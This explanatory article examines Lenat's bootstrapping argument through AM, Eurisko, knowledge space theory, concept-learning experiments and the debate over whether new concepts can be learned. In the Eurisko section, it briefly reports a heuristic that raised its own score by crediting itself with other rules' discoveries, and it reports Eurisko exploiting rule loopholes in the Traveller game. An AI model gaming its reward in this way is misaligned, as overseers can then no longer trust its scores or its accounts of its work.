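# The bootstrapping problem in learning systems: why machines that know little learn slowly

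## The argument that machines learn slowly because they know little

The bootstrapping problem in machine learning is the difficulty of getting a learner started when learning depends on knowledge it does not yet have. A person who knows no chemistry gets little out of a chemistry journal, and a program that knows almost nothing has the same difficulty with nearly every subject. In the 1980s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat argued that this lack of knowledge was holding machine learning back more than any weakness in learning methods. His three-page editorial *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) opens with the question "Why don't our learning programs just keep on going and become generally intelligent?"

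Lenat argued that machines learn slowly because they know little, even though a program should be able to build on whatever it learns. In his words, "most of our learning occurs at the fringe of what we already know". The fringe is the set of things a learner does not yet know but could learn next from what it knows now. A child who can count, for example, is ready for addition but not for logarithms. The more a learner knows, the longer its fringe, so Lenat concluded that "not knowing much implies slow learning". Knowledge here means prior knowledge, which is everything a learner brings to a task, whether built in, taught or learned earlier.

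Two years before the editorial, Lenat had made the same point at more length with Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that imitate a specialist by applying a large set of hand-written rules). In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum observed that such programs perform well mainly because of the specific knowledge in them, and hardly at all because of clever reasoning methods. They reasoned that learning is a task like any other, so it too should depend on specific knowledge. They called this "Knowledge Facilitates Learning (Catch 22)" and warned that anyone who starts with little knowledge should not "expect to learn a lot quickly". A learner with no theory of its subject, they argued, cannot easily tell whether a new generalisation will be useful, and can find out only slowly.

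The word "bootstrap" has other technical uses. Statisticians bootstrap when they resample one data set many times to estimate how uncertain a result is. Programmers bootstrap a compiler when they use a simple version of it to translate a fuller version written in the language it compiles. Neither use concerns how fast a learner learns, but the compiler is a fair analogy because somebody has to write the first version by other means.

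### AM

Lenat came to this view through about ten years of work on two programs rather than through theory. Both programs started well and then made less and less progress.

AM, Lenat's doctoral project, was coded in the summer of 1975 to explore elementary set theory without aiming at any particular theorem. According to *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982), it began with 243 heuristics and 115 concepts, such as sets, lists, union and composition, each with little more than a definition. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try next without guaranteeing success. One of AM's heuristics applied to any operation that takes two things of the same kind, and suggested using the same thing for both. This turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring.

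AM stored each concept as a record with about twenty slots for examples, generalisations, conjectures, analogies and the like. Filling each empty slot was a job, so AM started with roughly 2,000 jobs. It put the jobs on an agenda, listed reasons for doing each one, and prioritised them by the quality of those reasons. AM then repeatedly took the top job, collected the heuristics attached to its concept and to any more general concept, and ran them. The heuristics filled slots, added jobs to the agenda, and sometimes created a new concept with empty slots of its own.

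An early task on AM's route to the prime numbers was to find examples of equal sets. AM tried the definition of equality on random pairs of sets, and nearly every pair failed. It then applied another heuristic, which was to look for a looser version of any concept that failed in over 90 per cent of the cases tried. The definition of equality was a short program that compared the first elements of two lists and then compared the rest, and a third heuristic loosened it by deleting one of the two comparisons. One deletion left a test for whether the lists had the same first element, which led to little, and the other left a test for whether they had the same length.

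Lenat's thesis chapter *Results* (1976) describes the next steps task by task. A procedure called Canonize searched for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length equal, and found one by replacing every element with the symbol T. Lenat, who was watching, renamed these lists of T's "Numbers". AM produced addition by restricting an existing operation, which pooled two collections, to the new objects. It reached multiplication in several ways, including repeated addition. By inverting multiplication, it found the ways to factorise a number, and from those it obtained the number's divisors. It then sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. Every number had at least one, only 1 had exactly one, and the primes had exactly two. AM went on to conjecture that every number has a single factorisation into primes, and that every even number is a sum of primes.

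Lenat labelled the second of these Goldbach's conjecture. The claim as worded in the trace is trivial, because any even number is a sum of twos. Goldbach's conjecture concerns sums of exactly two primes, and only a footnote to a later step mentions two. Some of the content of AM's discoveries therefore came from the person reading them. Lenat also supplied efficient procedures for square roots, factorisation and divisors when AM's own proved too slow.

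In its longest run, which took an hour of computing, AM defined some 200 new concepts. About half were reasonable, and Lenat's thesis counted about 25 as real successes. The run ended when the computer ran out of memory, but the quality of the concepts had already declined. Lenat traced the decline to AM's heuristics, all of which came from set theory. When AM worked on pairs of neighbouring primes, it had no rules about such pairs, or about primes, divisors, multiplication or addition, and the nearest rules it could use were about the union of sets. The share of useless definitions rose sharply, and AM spent time on such things as numbers that are both odd and even. Adding a few dozen concepts from plane geometry led to the same decline, and adding geometry heuristics as well only delayed it.

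The thesis chapter also reports experiments on how AM chose what to work on. AM kept a score for the worth of each concept. When Lenat reset all the starting scores to the same number, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long over each. Picking at random among the top twenty jobs, instead of taking the best, also slowed AM by a factor of about three. When Lenat flattened the scores, stopped AM from ever discarding a job and let it pick at random from the whole agenda, it slowed down by a factor of a hundred or more. So AM's speed depended heavily on its estimates of what was promising, which are one kind of prior knowledge. The evidence on the amount of starting knowledge is thinner. Lenat mentions that AM could find nothing interesting to do when only the first few, partly finished concepts were in place, which is relevant but only an anecdote.

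### Eurisko

If AM stalled because it lacked heuristics suited to number theory, the obvious remedy was a program that could find new ones as it ran. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the revised method. The learner gathers data about its newest concepts, looks for regularities, tests hypotheses and defines new terms, as AM had done. After watching AM fail, Lenat added two steps. The learner must occasionally use hindsight to form new heuristics and, more rarely, change how it represents its subject.

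Eurisko, the successor to AM, treated heuristics as concepts, so that heuristics could operate on other heuristics. The results were terrible for years, but Lenat eventually worked out why, as he explains in *EURISKO* (1983). AM's mathematical concepts were short programs in Lisp, a language that suits mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition often yields another meaningful definition. A heuristic could run to more than a page of Lisp, and a small change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat fixed this by splitting each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which shrank the average part from 60 lines to 3. Altered heuristics then began to make sense. Eurisko eventually proposed some new labels itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but Lenat devised much of the scheme.

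Eurisko's best-known success was in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under rules that fill several books. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. Eurisko then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules for the next fleet. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and lightly armed, and it could lose fifteen of them for every five it sank and still win comfortably. It won the national tournament in 1981 and, with a new fleet under altered rules, again in 1982.

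But Lenat went through the program's output every morning, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he gave 60% of the credit for the first win to himself and 40% to the program. Eurisko also won by finding loopholes in the rules. For example, damage to a ship's crew reduced the crew's size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and gave them 101.

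Eurisko did less well in mathematics, where AM had done well. After about 500 hours it had considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. By Lenat's account, it found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Some of the new heuristics went wrong in novel ways. One reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, and Lenat had to block access to part of the code to prevent such behavior.

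Heuristics about heuristics only postponed AM's problem. A rule for improving rules is also compiled experience, useful in situations like those it came from, and it needs some standard for judging the rules it produces. Once the program moves far enough from its starting point, those rules stop working too. By 1987 Eurisko had run for several thousand hours in half a dozen subjects, and Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that it was limited by its lack of "a massive fraction of consensus reality", their term for the things everybody knows and nobody bothers to write down, rather than by computing time or representation. They compared AM and Eurisko to a campfire that goes out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a blaze.

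The Traveller result doesn't fit this diagnosis well. Lenat thought Eurisko's lack of common sense had *helped* there, because the program had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like. The game was also a small closed world in which a simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes and produced a clear winner. A program that knows little can apparently get quite far when attempts are that quick and that easy to score.

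### How much the two programs prove

Some critics doubted that anyone could learn much from AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as their main example of the bad habit in artificial intelligence of building large, impressive programs without stating clearly what theory they embody. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". The published rules contained phrases such as "not very often" with no account of how the program computed them, and the control loop seemed more complicated than Lenat had described. A reader could not tell how much the heuristics contributed to AM's results.

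Lenat and Brown (1984) replied in the same journal with *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They admitted a few real inconsistencies and attributed most of the others to misreading or to brief English paraphrases of trivial code. Their larger concession was that the small routines behind phrases like "not often" and "similar to" contained a good deal of mathematical knowledge, as did the choice of Lisp. AM therefore began with more knowledge than its 115 concepts and 243 heuristics, and nobody had measured the rest. This mildly supports the view that knowledge drives learning, but it makes it harder to say how much discovery a given amount of knowledge produced.

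Ken Haase of MIT, who partly rebuilt both programs, offered a different diagnosis in *Discovery Systems* (1987). He argued that discovery is a cycle that continues only if each new concept can serve as raw material for the process that made it. Canonize broke the cycle because it could detect only a fixed handful of patterns in how lists vary, and the rows of T's it produced had no internal structure in which to detect them. After taking AM from sets to numbers, it never worked again. If Haase is right, AM stalled partly because of the form of its knowledge rather than the amount, and more knowledge in the same form would only have delayed the stall.

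The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had run the follow-up studies needed to explain why it succeeded and then failed. The complaint seems fair. Lenat himself blamed missing heuristics in 1982, a mismatch between language and subject in 1983, and a shortage of general knowledge in 1987. All three explanations may be true. But nobody could test the last one by giving Eurisko a large stock of general knowledge and seeing whether its learning became self-sustaining, because no such stock existed at the time. AM and Eurisko make the argument plausible, but they are poor evidence for any particular version of it.

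### The argument in four premises

Separated from the two programs, the argument runs as follows.

1. New learning extends, combines or refines what the learner already knows.
2. A learner that knows little gets little from each attempt.
3. The rate of learning rises with the amount known.
4. So the first large stock of knowledge must come from somewhere other than the system's own learning.

AM illustrates the first premise. It derived primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the pooling of collections. But AM could make new concepts only by altering or combining old ones, so it could hardly have behaved otherwise. Its example doesn't show whether the premise holds for other kinds of learners.

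AM's failed search for equal sets illustrates the second premise. Hundreds of random pairs turned out to be unequal, and no single failure was useful. AM learned from them, and arrived at the idea of number, only because it already had a rule for what to do when successes are rare.

The third premise is the strongest claim of the four, and the first two do not establish it. A learner who knows more has more options for what to learn next, but each further step might be harder, or the easy discoveries might run out. Lenat and Feigenbaum nonetheless expected learning by discovery to accelerate constantly. They drew a graph of this, placing every program written up to then on the flat stretch at the far left.

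The fourth is really a conclusion, and it needs a further premise. If learning speeds up as knowledge accumulates, a machine given enough time should get through the slow stretch on its own, and one that makes attempts a million times faster than Eurisko might do so in an afternoon. The missing premise is that the slow stretch is too long to wait out at any speed likely to be available. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed this, and said plainly that learning would not be an effective way to reach the point where learning takes off. This was a quantitative judgement made with 1980s computers in mind, and it is the part of the argument most vulnerable to later developments.

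### Two places the first knowledge could come from

Seed knowledge is what a system is given before it begins to learn for itself. Lenat thought the seed had to be very large, since even Eurisko knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. Lenat and Feigenbaum put the total that a person knows at about a million frames, a frame being a record with slots much like AM's concepts. They based this on three estimates. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames an article, gives 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project was planning on 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky of MIT had suggested that people form about four lasting memories an hour, which comes to 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to the age of 21. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because each figure depends on a guess about what counts as one item, and Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged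 that counting brain connections would give far larger numbers.

Lenat saw two ways to supply the seed. One, the "100% Natural Approach", is to give a machine a childlike upbringing. Researchers would work out all the instincts, drives and predispositions that evolution has built into people, and how a newborn turns raw perception into usable knowledge. They would put all this into a machine with a suitable body and then raise it for years, letting it play, bump into walls and go to kindergarten. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already pointed out that children get a seed too, from evolution, which answers the objection that they seem to learn from nothing. An infant's brain is already suited to learning simple facts about the world, and its eyes deliver edges, shapes and motion instead of raw light. The two authors suspected that working out the details was beyond twentieth-century science.

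The other way, "Prime the Pump", is hand-coding, in which people write facts and rules directly into the system. Lenat wanted to codify the tens of millions of facts, rules of thumb and stories that a newspaper writer can assume every reader knows, and from 1984 he directed a project called Cyc to do it. Once the system had enough initial knowledge, by either route, ordinary learning at the edge of what it knew would take over, and people could teach it much as they teach each other, with graded readings, good questions and apt metaphors for the hard parts.

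Lenat's list does not include reading as a source of the seed itself. Lenat and Feigenbaum had explained why with examples such as "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." A reader takes "it" to be the dog, but would take it to be the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it." The grammar allows both readings, so the reader has to choose between them using knowledge about dogs, windows and people. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a machine would need between 20 and 50 per cent of the million pieces of common knowledge before people could communicate with it properly, so they scheduled learning from text for the second decade of their programme, after the hand-coding.

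## What it means to learn at the fringe of what is known

The first premise of Lenat's argument is that new learning extends, combines or refines what the learner already knows. A child who can count to twenty extends her knowledge when she learns to count to thirty. She combines two skills when she uses multiplication and addition to find the area of an L-shaped room. If she calls every four-legged animal a dog, she refines that concept when she learns that cats are not dogs.

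Lenat's 1989 editorial also treats fringe reasoning and analogical reasoning as nearly the same thing. One of its examples is whether vaccination has a military analogue. An analogy combines the structure of one subject with the content of another, and the two subjects can be far apart, so Lenat's fringe includes more than the topics closest to what a learner already knows.

It is hard to think of learning that draws on nothing the learner already has. Someone who memorises a stranger's phone number learns something unconnected to the rest of her knowledge, but she already knows the digits. Even a newborn starts with what evolution has given it. The best candidate is learning a concept that the learner could not have assembled from her old ones. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for fifty years about whether anybody ever learns such a concept.

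The premise also has weaker and stronger versions. In 1989 Lenat claimed only that *most* learning happens at the fringe, but he dropped the "most" in a later article on Cyc (Lenat, 1995). Lenat and Feigenbaum had already quoted a stronger remark by a researcher named Porter: "Nothing new is learned except with respect to what's already known." A single exception would refute Porter's version, but it is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as one.

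### The fringe in knowledge space theory

The most exact account of a fringe comes from mathematical psychology. In 1985 Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne began to develop knowledge space theory, which describes what a student knows without reducing it to a test score. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) presents the theory and its main results.

The theory divides a school subject into items, which are types of problem, such as solving a quadratic equation with whole-number coefficients. A knowledge state is the set of all the items a student has mastered. Only some sets are feasible, because hardly any student can solve quadratic equations without being able to multiply. The outer fringe of a state K is the set of items q outside K for which adding q to K gives another feasible state, K ∪ {q}. These are the items the student could learn next without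 having to learn something else first.

Suppose that, of five arithmetic skills, addition and subtraction each require counting, multiplication requires addition, and division requires both subtraction and multiplication. These skills can form 32 different sets, but only eight include every prerequisite of the skills they contain.

| What the learner knows | Outer fringe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Counting |
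| Counting | Addition, subtraction |
| Counting, addition | Subtraction, multiplication |
| Counting, subtraction | Addition |
| Counting, addition, subtraction | Multiplication |
| Counting, addition, multiplication | Subtraction |
| Counting, addition, subtraction, multiplication | Division |
| All five | Nothing |

A learner who knows nothing has one possible next step, and one who knows counting and addition has two. This is the growth Lenat had in mind. But a learner who knows counting and subtraction, also two skills, has only one next step, which is fewer than she had before she learned subtraction.

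Doignon and Falmagne add two conditions that make the fringe's behaviour easy to follow. Learning smoothness means that a student can get from any state to any larger one by mastering items one at a time. Learning consistency means that knowing more never prevents a student from learning something new, so an item that enters the fringe stays there until the student learns it. Each step therefore removes one item from the fringe and adds any items it unlocks, so the fringe grows only when a step unlocks at least two. In the example, counting unlocks at least two items, but subtraction, learned second, unlocks none because division also requires multiplication, which the student hasn't learned yet.

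The narrow fringe at the start therefore comes from the prerequisites. If the five items were the capitals of five countries, with no prerequisites among them, all 32 sets would be feasible, a complete beginner could learn any of the five, and the fringe would only shrink from there. Lenat's claim that a learner's fringe lengthens as it learns is therefore empirical. It holds where a few basic skills are prerequisites for many others, and fails where knowledge consists of separate facts.

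School algebra seems to lie in between. Doignon and Falmagne give an example with ten items from a beginners' course, in which 34 of the 1,024 possible sets are feasible. The beginner's fringe has three items: plotting a point, completing an equivalent fraction, and multiplying a decimal by a whole number. A student who has learned those three, plus integer addition and graphing integer functions, also has three items in her fringe: dividing expressions with exponents, multiplying two binomials, and graphing a line from its equation. The example shows that the fringe need not grow quickly, but it covers only ten of the course's roughly 650 items, so it can't settle how the fringe of the whole subject grows.

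### How well the fringe predicts learning

ALEKS, a commercial tutoring program used by millions of students, applies the theory. It estimates a student's state with up to about 30 questions, offers her the items in her outer fringe, and updates the state when she masters one. Doignon and Falmagne put a student's chance of learning a fringe item at about 93 per cent. *A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (2021), by Uzun, Doble and colleagues, who work for the company that makes ALEKS, reported success in 81 per cent of nearly 39 million attempts in sixth-grade mathematics, 84 per cent in first-year algebra and 94 per cent in college algebra. Uzun and colleagues suspect that the differences reflect how motivated the students are.

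These rates are high, but they have no comparison group. ALEKS offers students only fringe items, so we can't tell from these figures how often the same students would have succeeded with items further out. Some indirect evidence comes from an extra question that the program picks at random from the whole course during each assessment. On a college placement test, students answered about 70 per cent of these questions correctly when the item was in the nearest layer inside their estimated state, about 27 per cent when it was in the first layer beyond it, and almost none when it was about eight layers out. These figures measure what students can already do, not what they could learn, but they show that an item's distance from what a student knows predicts its difficulty.

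The fringe of a student's knowledge seems to be gradual rather than sharp. The standard statistical model for the theory assumes that, apart from careless errors and lucky guesses, a student's chance of answering an item depends only on whether she has mastered it. The rate of correct answers should then jump once, at the edge of what she has mastered. Uzun, Doble and colleagues instead found an S-shaped curve, although errors in estimating what each student had mastered could account for part of the slope. Researchers can also locate a fringe directly from success rates, as when they define a language model's edge of competence as the tasks it fails often but not always.

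The same data offer weak evidence that new learning strengthens old learning. Uzun, Doble and colleagues analysed 8.35 million questions about skills students had learned earlier in ALEKS. For skills at the edge of the student's state, correct answers levelled off at around 60 per cent over about ten weeks. For skills five or more layers inside, the figure was about 80 per cent. Students may remember these deeper skills better because they keep using them to learn others, but deeper skills also tend to be simpler, which would make them easier to remember anyway.

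Users of knowledge space theory infer prerequisites between skills from experts and from large amounts of student data, but the theory doesn't explain why one skill requires another. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, tries to derive prerequisites from limited attention. In this model, new material leaves a remainder that the learner can't yet represent, and the learner can attend to only a fixed number of the remainder's dimensions at once. If the remainder is spread over too many dimensions, the learner makes no progress until other lessons have shrunk it. Something counts as a prerequisite if learning it shrinks the remainder enough for the learner to attend to it.

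Amornbunchornvej does not test this theoretical proposal on people or machines. It implies that a learner that can attend to more at once needs fewer prerequisites, so an order of learning that is unavoidable for a six-year-old might be optional for a machine. This complicates arguments that reason from how children learn to how computers do.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Psychologists had similar ideas long before Lenat. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help from an adult or a more capable child. Instruction helps most inside that zone. In Vygotsky's version, the fringe depends partly on the teacher, since a good explanation may bring a problem within reach when a poor one would not.

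The American psychologist David Ausubel wrote in 1968 that the most important influence on learning is what the learner already knows, and that teachers should find this out and teach accordingly. He also distinguished meaningful learning, in which a student connects new material to ideas she already has, from rote learning, in which she memorises it word for word without connecting it to what she knows. Rote learning is a partial exception to Lenat's premise, because people can learn this way, though they tend to do it slowly and forget the results.

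In artificial intelligence, the idea that you can't learn anything unless you almost know it already is called Martin's law. Patrick Winston of MIT credited it to a colleague, William Martin. One example is a program Winston wrote around 1970, which he explains in an MIT lecture. It learned what an arch is from a series of toy-block structures.

The program learns four definite things about arches from one initial example and five further structures. The example is two upright blocks supporting a third, which the program describes as a network of relations. The teacher then presents a near miss, with the same three blocks but the uprights no longer supporting the top. Its description differs from the first in just one kind of relation, so the program concludes that support is essential. In the next near miss the uprights touch each other, and the program concludes that they must not. The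 teacher then shows it arches with a red top and then a blue top, from which it learns that colour doesn't matter, and an arch with a wedge on top, from which it learns that the top needn't be a brick.

The method works because each structure differs from the current model in only one way. If a structure lacked support, had uprights that touched, and had an odd shape on top, the program could not determine which difference had disqualified it. The program also needs the relations "supports" and "touches" in its vocabulary from the start. It almost knows what an arch is when it has the right terms to describe one and has only one error to correct at a time.

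### Experiments on the order of lessons

If learners build on what they have just learned, the same evidence should teach them different things when presented in a different order. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley tested this in four experiments with 570 people recruited online, reported in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024).

Participants watched a "magic egg" with some stripes and spots roll into a stick made of segments, and the stick changed length. The hidden rule was that the new length equalled the number of stripes times the old length, minus the number of spots. Each person saw three examples, wrote down a guess about the rule and predicted the results for eight new pairs of egg and stick. Then they saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, and did the same. A random prediction would be right about 6 per cent of the time.

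One group first saw eggs on which only the stripes mattered, then eggs with spots as well. Another group saw the same two batches in the opposite order, so both groups ended with identical evidence. In the first two experiments together, the group that began with stripes predicted 44.7 per cent of the new cases correctly, against 22.6 per cent for the other group. In their written guesses, 37.8 per cent of the first group gave the true rule, against 6 per cent of the second. Of those in the first group who had worked out the multiplication from the first three examples, 79 per cent went on to find the whole rule.

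Most of the group that began with the harder examples failed, and their early guesses made the simple examples less helpful to them. After the first batch, 89 per cent of the group wrote complicated guesses, such as one rule for eggs with more stripes than spots and another for eggs with fewer. When the simple examples arrived, half of these people kept their complicated rule or added to it. Only about a quarter of the group noticed that one feature multiplied the length, whereas 40 per cent of the other group had noticed this after seeing the simple examples alone.

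Under the consistency condition in knowledge space theory, knowing more never gets in the way of learning. The wrong rule about eggs doesn't violate this condition, because the theory's states include only skills that a student has mastered. But real learners build on their mistakes as well as their knowledge, so premise one would be more accurate if it referred to what the learner already *believes*.

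To explain the results, Zhao and colleagues built a model that keeps a library of concepts. The library begins with the number of stripes, the number of spots, the length of the stick, the numbers 0 to 3, and the operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. The model tries short formulas at random, favours those that fit the examples, and adds a few to the library, where each becomes a single building block for later formulas.

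A rough count shows how much storing a partial rule can shorten the search. With seven basic quantities and three operations, there are 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 formulas that use one operation, including "stripes times length", and 2 × 3² × 7³ = 6,174 that use two, including the full rule. Many are equivalent, but that matters little here. A learner who has stored "stripes times length" has eight quantities instead of seven, so the full rule is now one of 3 × 8 × 8 = 192 formulas with a single operation. The two searches together cover at most 339 formulas instead of thousands. The model samples formulas rather than listing them all, but it benefits for the same reason.

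A model with the same starting concepts but no library failed to reproduce the effect of order, because it usually found the true rule once it had seen all six examples. Models based on similarity or regression fitted people's predictions much worse. The best-fitting model was a version of the library model that sometimes went back over the examples in reverse order, as participants could by scrolling up.

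One test gave a less clear result. In the later experiments, some people learned that spots subtract from the length before they saw examples involving stripes. If people simply reuse whatever they learn first, they should have concluded that the egg subtracts the spots and then multiplies, a different rule that fitted the six examples equally well. Only five people stated that rule. In this group, 8.7 per cent found the original rule, against 25.4 per cent of those who learned about multiplication first, so the order still mattered. But people also seem to prefer rules that add or subtract at the end, whatever they learned first.

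The experiments support the premise in its "most learning" form, for adults solving a small puzzle in about ten minutes. The library model also suggests why the premise might hold, since building on stored results lets a learner with modest search capacity reach ideas it could not have found in one go. In *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley contrast this with the usual machine learning approach of using a larger system, more data and more training. They place their model among programs that build libraries from tasks they have already solved. The experiments can't show where multiplication comes from, because the participants already knew how to multiply.

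### How a learner could get a new concept

The most serious objection to the premise starts from that gap. If all learning rearranges what the learner already has, it seems that nobody could ever learn an entirely new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted this conclusion, and in *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued roughly as follows.

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing the hypothesis on examples.
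2. To form the hypothesis, the learner must already be able to express it in thought. Nobody can guess that "bachelor" means an unmarried man without the concepts of being unmarried and being a man.
3. So learning a concept never lets anyone think something that they could not, in principle, have thought before.
4. A concept that has no simpler parts can't be learned at all, and must be innate.

Fodor also thought that very few ordinary concepts can be broken down into simpler ones. It follows that most are innate, even unlikely ones like *carburettor*. Many readers take this as proof that one of the steps in his argument is wrong, but they disagree about which.

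Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, rejects the claim that learning can't add expressive power. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) grants that infants are born with some concepts as well as senses. But she argues that children later build systems of concepts that are more powerful than anything they started with, and that sometimes can't be translated into the old terms. Carey (2014) says that meeting Fodor's challenge requires showing how people can learn new primitives, the concepts from which they build all their other thoughts.

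Her main example is number. Infants have one mental system that tracks up to three or four objects, and another that estimates larger quantities. Neither can represent exactly seven. Toddlers then learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a fixed sequence of words with almost no meaning, like "eeny, meeny, miny, mo". They learn what "one" means, then some months later "two", then "three". Eventually they notice that moving to the next word in the list corresponds to adding one object to the set. From then on, every number word they can recite stands for an exact number.

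Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The empty list is a placeholder that the child gives meaning by matching its order to the small sets she already understands. This is a plausible exception to the strong form of Lenat's premise, since the child ends up with a concept of seven that none of her earlier systems contained. It is also a very good example of the weak form, since she could not have done it without the list and the small numbers. *Bootstrapping Concepts via Hybridization*, a later philosophical reconstruction of Carey's account, makes the second point explicit by explaining each advance as a merger of representations from different domains, repeated many times.

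Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, doubted that the crucial inference does what Carey needs. The child concludes that the next word means one more object, but this settles what the words mean only if she already knows how the list continues. Rips (2008) illustrates the problem with twins, Jan and Fran, who both learn to count to nine, learn the meanings of the first three words and draw the same inference. Jan's list goes on to ten and beyond. Fran's goes round in a circle like the hours on a clock, so one word stands for several set sizes. The inference fits both lists, but only Jan's is the list of natural numbers. To rule out the circular list, a child would need to know something about the structure of the numbers, and Rips and his colleagues argue that she would then hardly need the inference.

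A good reply is that if Fran has really learned that "one" means *exactly* one object, she can't use it for a set of eleven, so the circular list is ruled out. The reply works, but it relies more on the child's earlier concepts, which must be exact. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, question whether infants' quantitative abilities lead to the mathematical concept of number at all.

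In *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (2012), Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman present a working model of learning number words. The model receives sets of objects paired with number words, in roughly the proportions parents use, and searches for a short program that gives the right word for each set. Its basic operations include tests for sets of one, two and three objects, ways of combining and dividing sets, a step to the next word in the counting list, and recursion, which lets a program call itself.

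With little data, the model favors a program that handles only "one". With more data, it moves to programs that handle "two" and then "three", much as children do. Then it jumps to a program that works for every word on the list. If the set has a single object, this program answers "one". Otherwise it removes an object, works out the word for what remains, and gives the next word on the list. The learner could also choose circular programs like Fran's, but they are more complicated and nothing in the data favors them. It therefore needs only a general preference for simple programs that fit the data, not a special rule against circular ones.

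The timing of the jump depends partly on a penalty that the three researchers placed on recursion, so the match with children is less impressive than it first looks. Fodor could also reply that the model proves his point, because its language could express the counting program before it had seen any data. He would be right about what the language could express, but a small programming language with recursion can express any computation. In that sense a newborn might "have" the concept of a carburettor, but she would still have to find it.

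### Whether the premise could be false

This distinction between what a learner can express and what it can find settles most of the dispute, at least for machines. Fodor's argument is about what a learner can express, while Lenat's is about what it can find in a reasonable time, which doesn't depend on whether a new concept was somehow implicit in the old ones. Recombination doesn't limit what a machine can learn if its starting operations are general enough, but it does affect which ideas the machine reaches first and how long the others take.

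Porter's version of the premise, that nothing new is learned except in relation to what is known, is close to true by definition, because a learner can only represent a new thing with the means of representation it already has. If "extending" what is known includes adding any fact at all, no result could count against the claim. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues take a related view in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models* (2023). They argue that innovation in a person's model of the world is *necessarily* incremental, and comes from small random changes to parts of the current model and new combinations of them. Their view has a similar problem, because any change looks like a recombination if the parts are small enough.

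The premise that learning happens at the fringe of what is known can be tested once someone specifies in advance what lies within a learner's reach. Knowledge space theory does this by listing each student's fringe. A fair test would randomly assign some students to items outside their fringe, and the theory would be wrong if they learned those items as easily as the ones inside it. Zhao and colleagues came closer to such a test, because they controlled what people learned first and could have found that it made no difference. On this evidence, most human learning in structured subjects happens at a fringe, which is all that Lenat's 1989 wording requires.

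A learner with little knowledge can still have many things to try. AM started with little knowledge and a long agenda of jobs, each one step from something already in its knowledge, but most of those jobs produced nothing useful. So the fact that learning builds on prior knowledge supports the bootstrapping argument less than it appears to.

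## Why early attempts teach a near-empty learner so little

The second premise of Lenat's argument is that a learner that knows little gets little from each attempt. *Bootstrap Learning Via Modular Concept Discovery* (Dechter, Malmaud and colleagues, 2013) explains why with an example from electronics. In it, someone who knows nothing about the subject has to build an adder, a counter and several other devices from a box of circuit parts. Her first attempts will probably all fail, and if her only feedback is whether a device works, she will learn almost nothing from them. Someone who knows basic circuit design will build a few devices that partly work, and can improve them by looking at where they go wrong.

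In information theory, the result of an attempt carries more information the harder it is to predict. If the attempt has an even chance of success, the result carries one bit. If only one attempt in 100 million succeeds, a failure carries about a hundred-millionth of a bit because it was almost certain. A success would carry about 27 bits, but successes are so rare that the average is less than a millionth of a bit per attempt.

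This calculation assumes a sparse reward, one given only for complete success. A game that rewards only a win has the same effect, and so does a test where a language model's every answer earns zero. The assumption would be weaker with richer feedback. If a circuit tester showed which outputs were wrong, even a beginner could learn something from a failure.

### How easier tasks shorten the search

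Suppose a learner writes programs by stringing together symbols from a set of ten, and the program it needs has eight symbols. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, strings of that length, and each failure rules out just one.

Suppose there are also two easier tasks, whose solutions are the two halves of the hard program. Each half is one of 10⁴ strings of four symbols, so the learner needs at most 20,000 trials to find both. It stores each half as a single new symbol, which brings its library to twelve entries. The hard program is now a pair of entries, and there are 12² = 144 possible pairs. The learner therefore needs at most about 20,000 trials in total, instead of 100 million. The library model that Zhao and colleagues used to explain the egg experiments saves effort in the same way.

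Intermediate tasks save more trials when the program is longer. A program of 16 symbols is one of 10¹⁶ strings. If there are tasks for its four quarters and its two halves, the learner needs at most 4 × 10⁴ trials for the quarters, 2 × 14² = 392 for the halves and 16² = 256 for the whole, a total of 40,648. With enough intermediate tasks, the number of trials rises exponentially only with the length of the longest piece the learner has to find in one go, rather than with the length of the whole program, as it does in a blind search.

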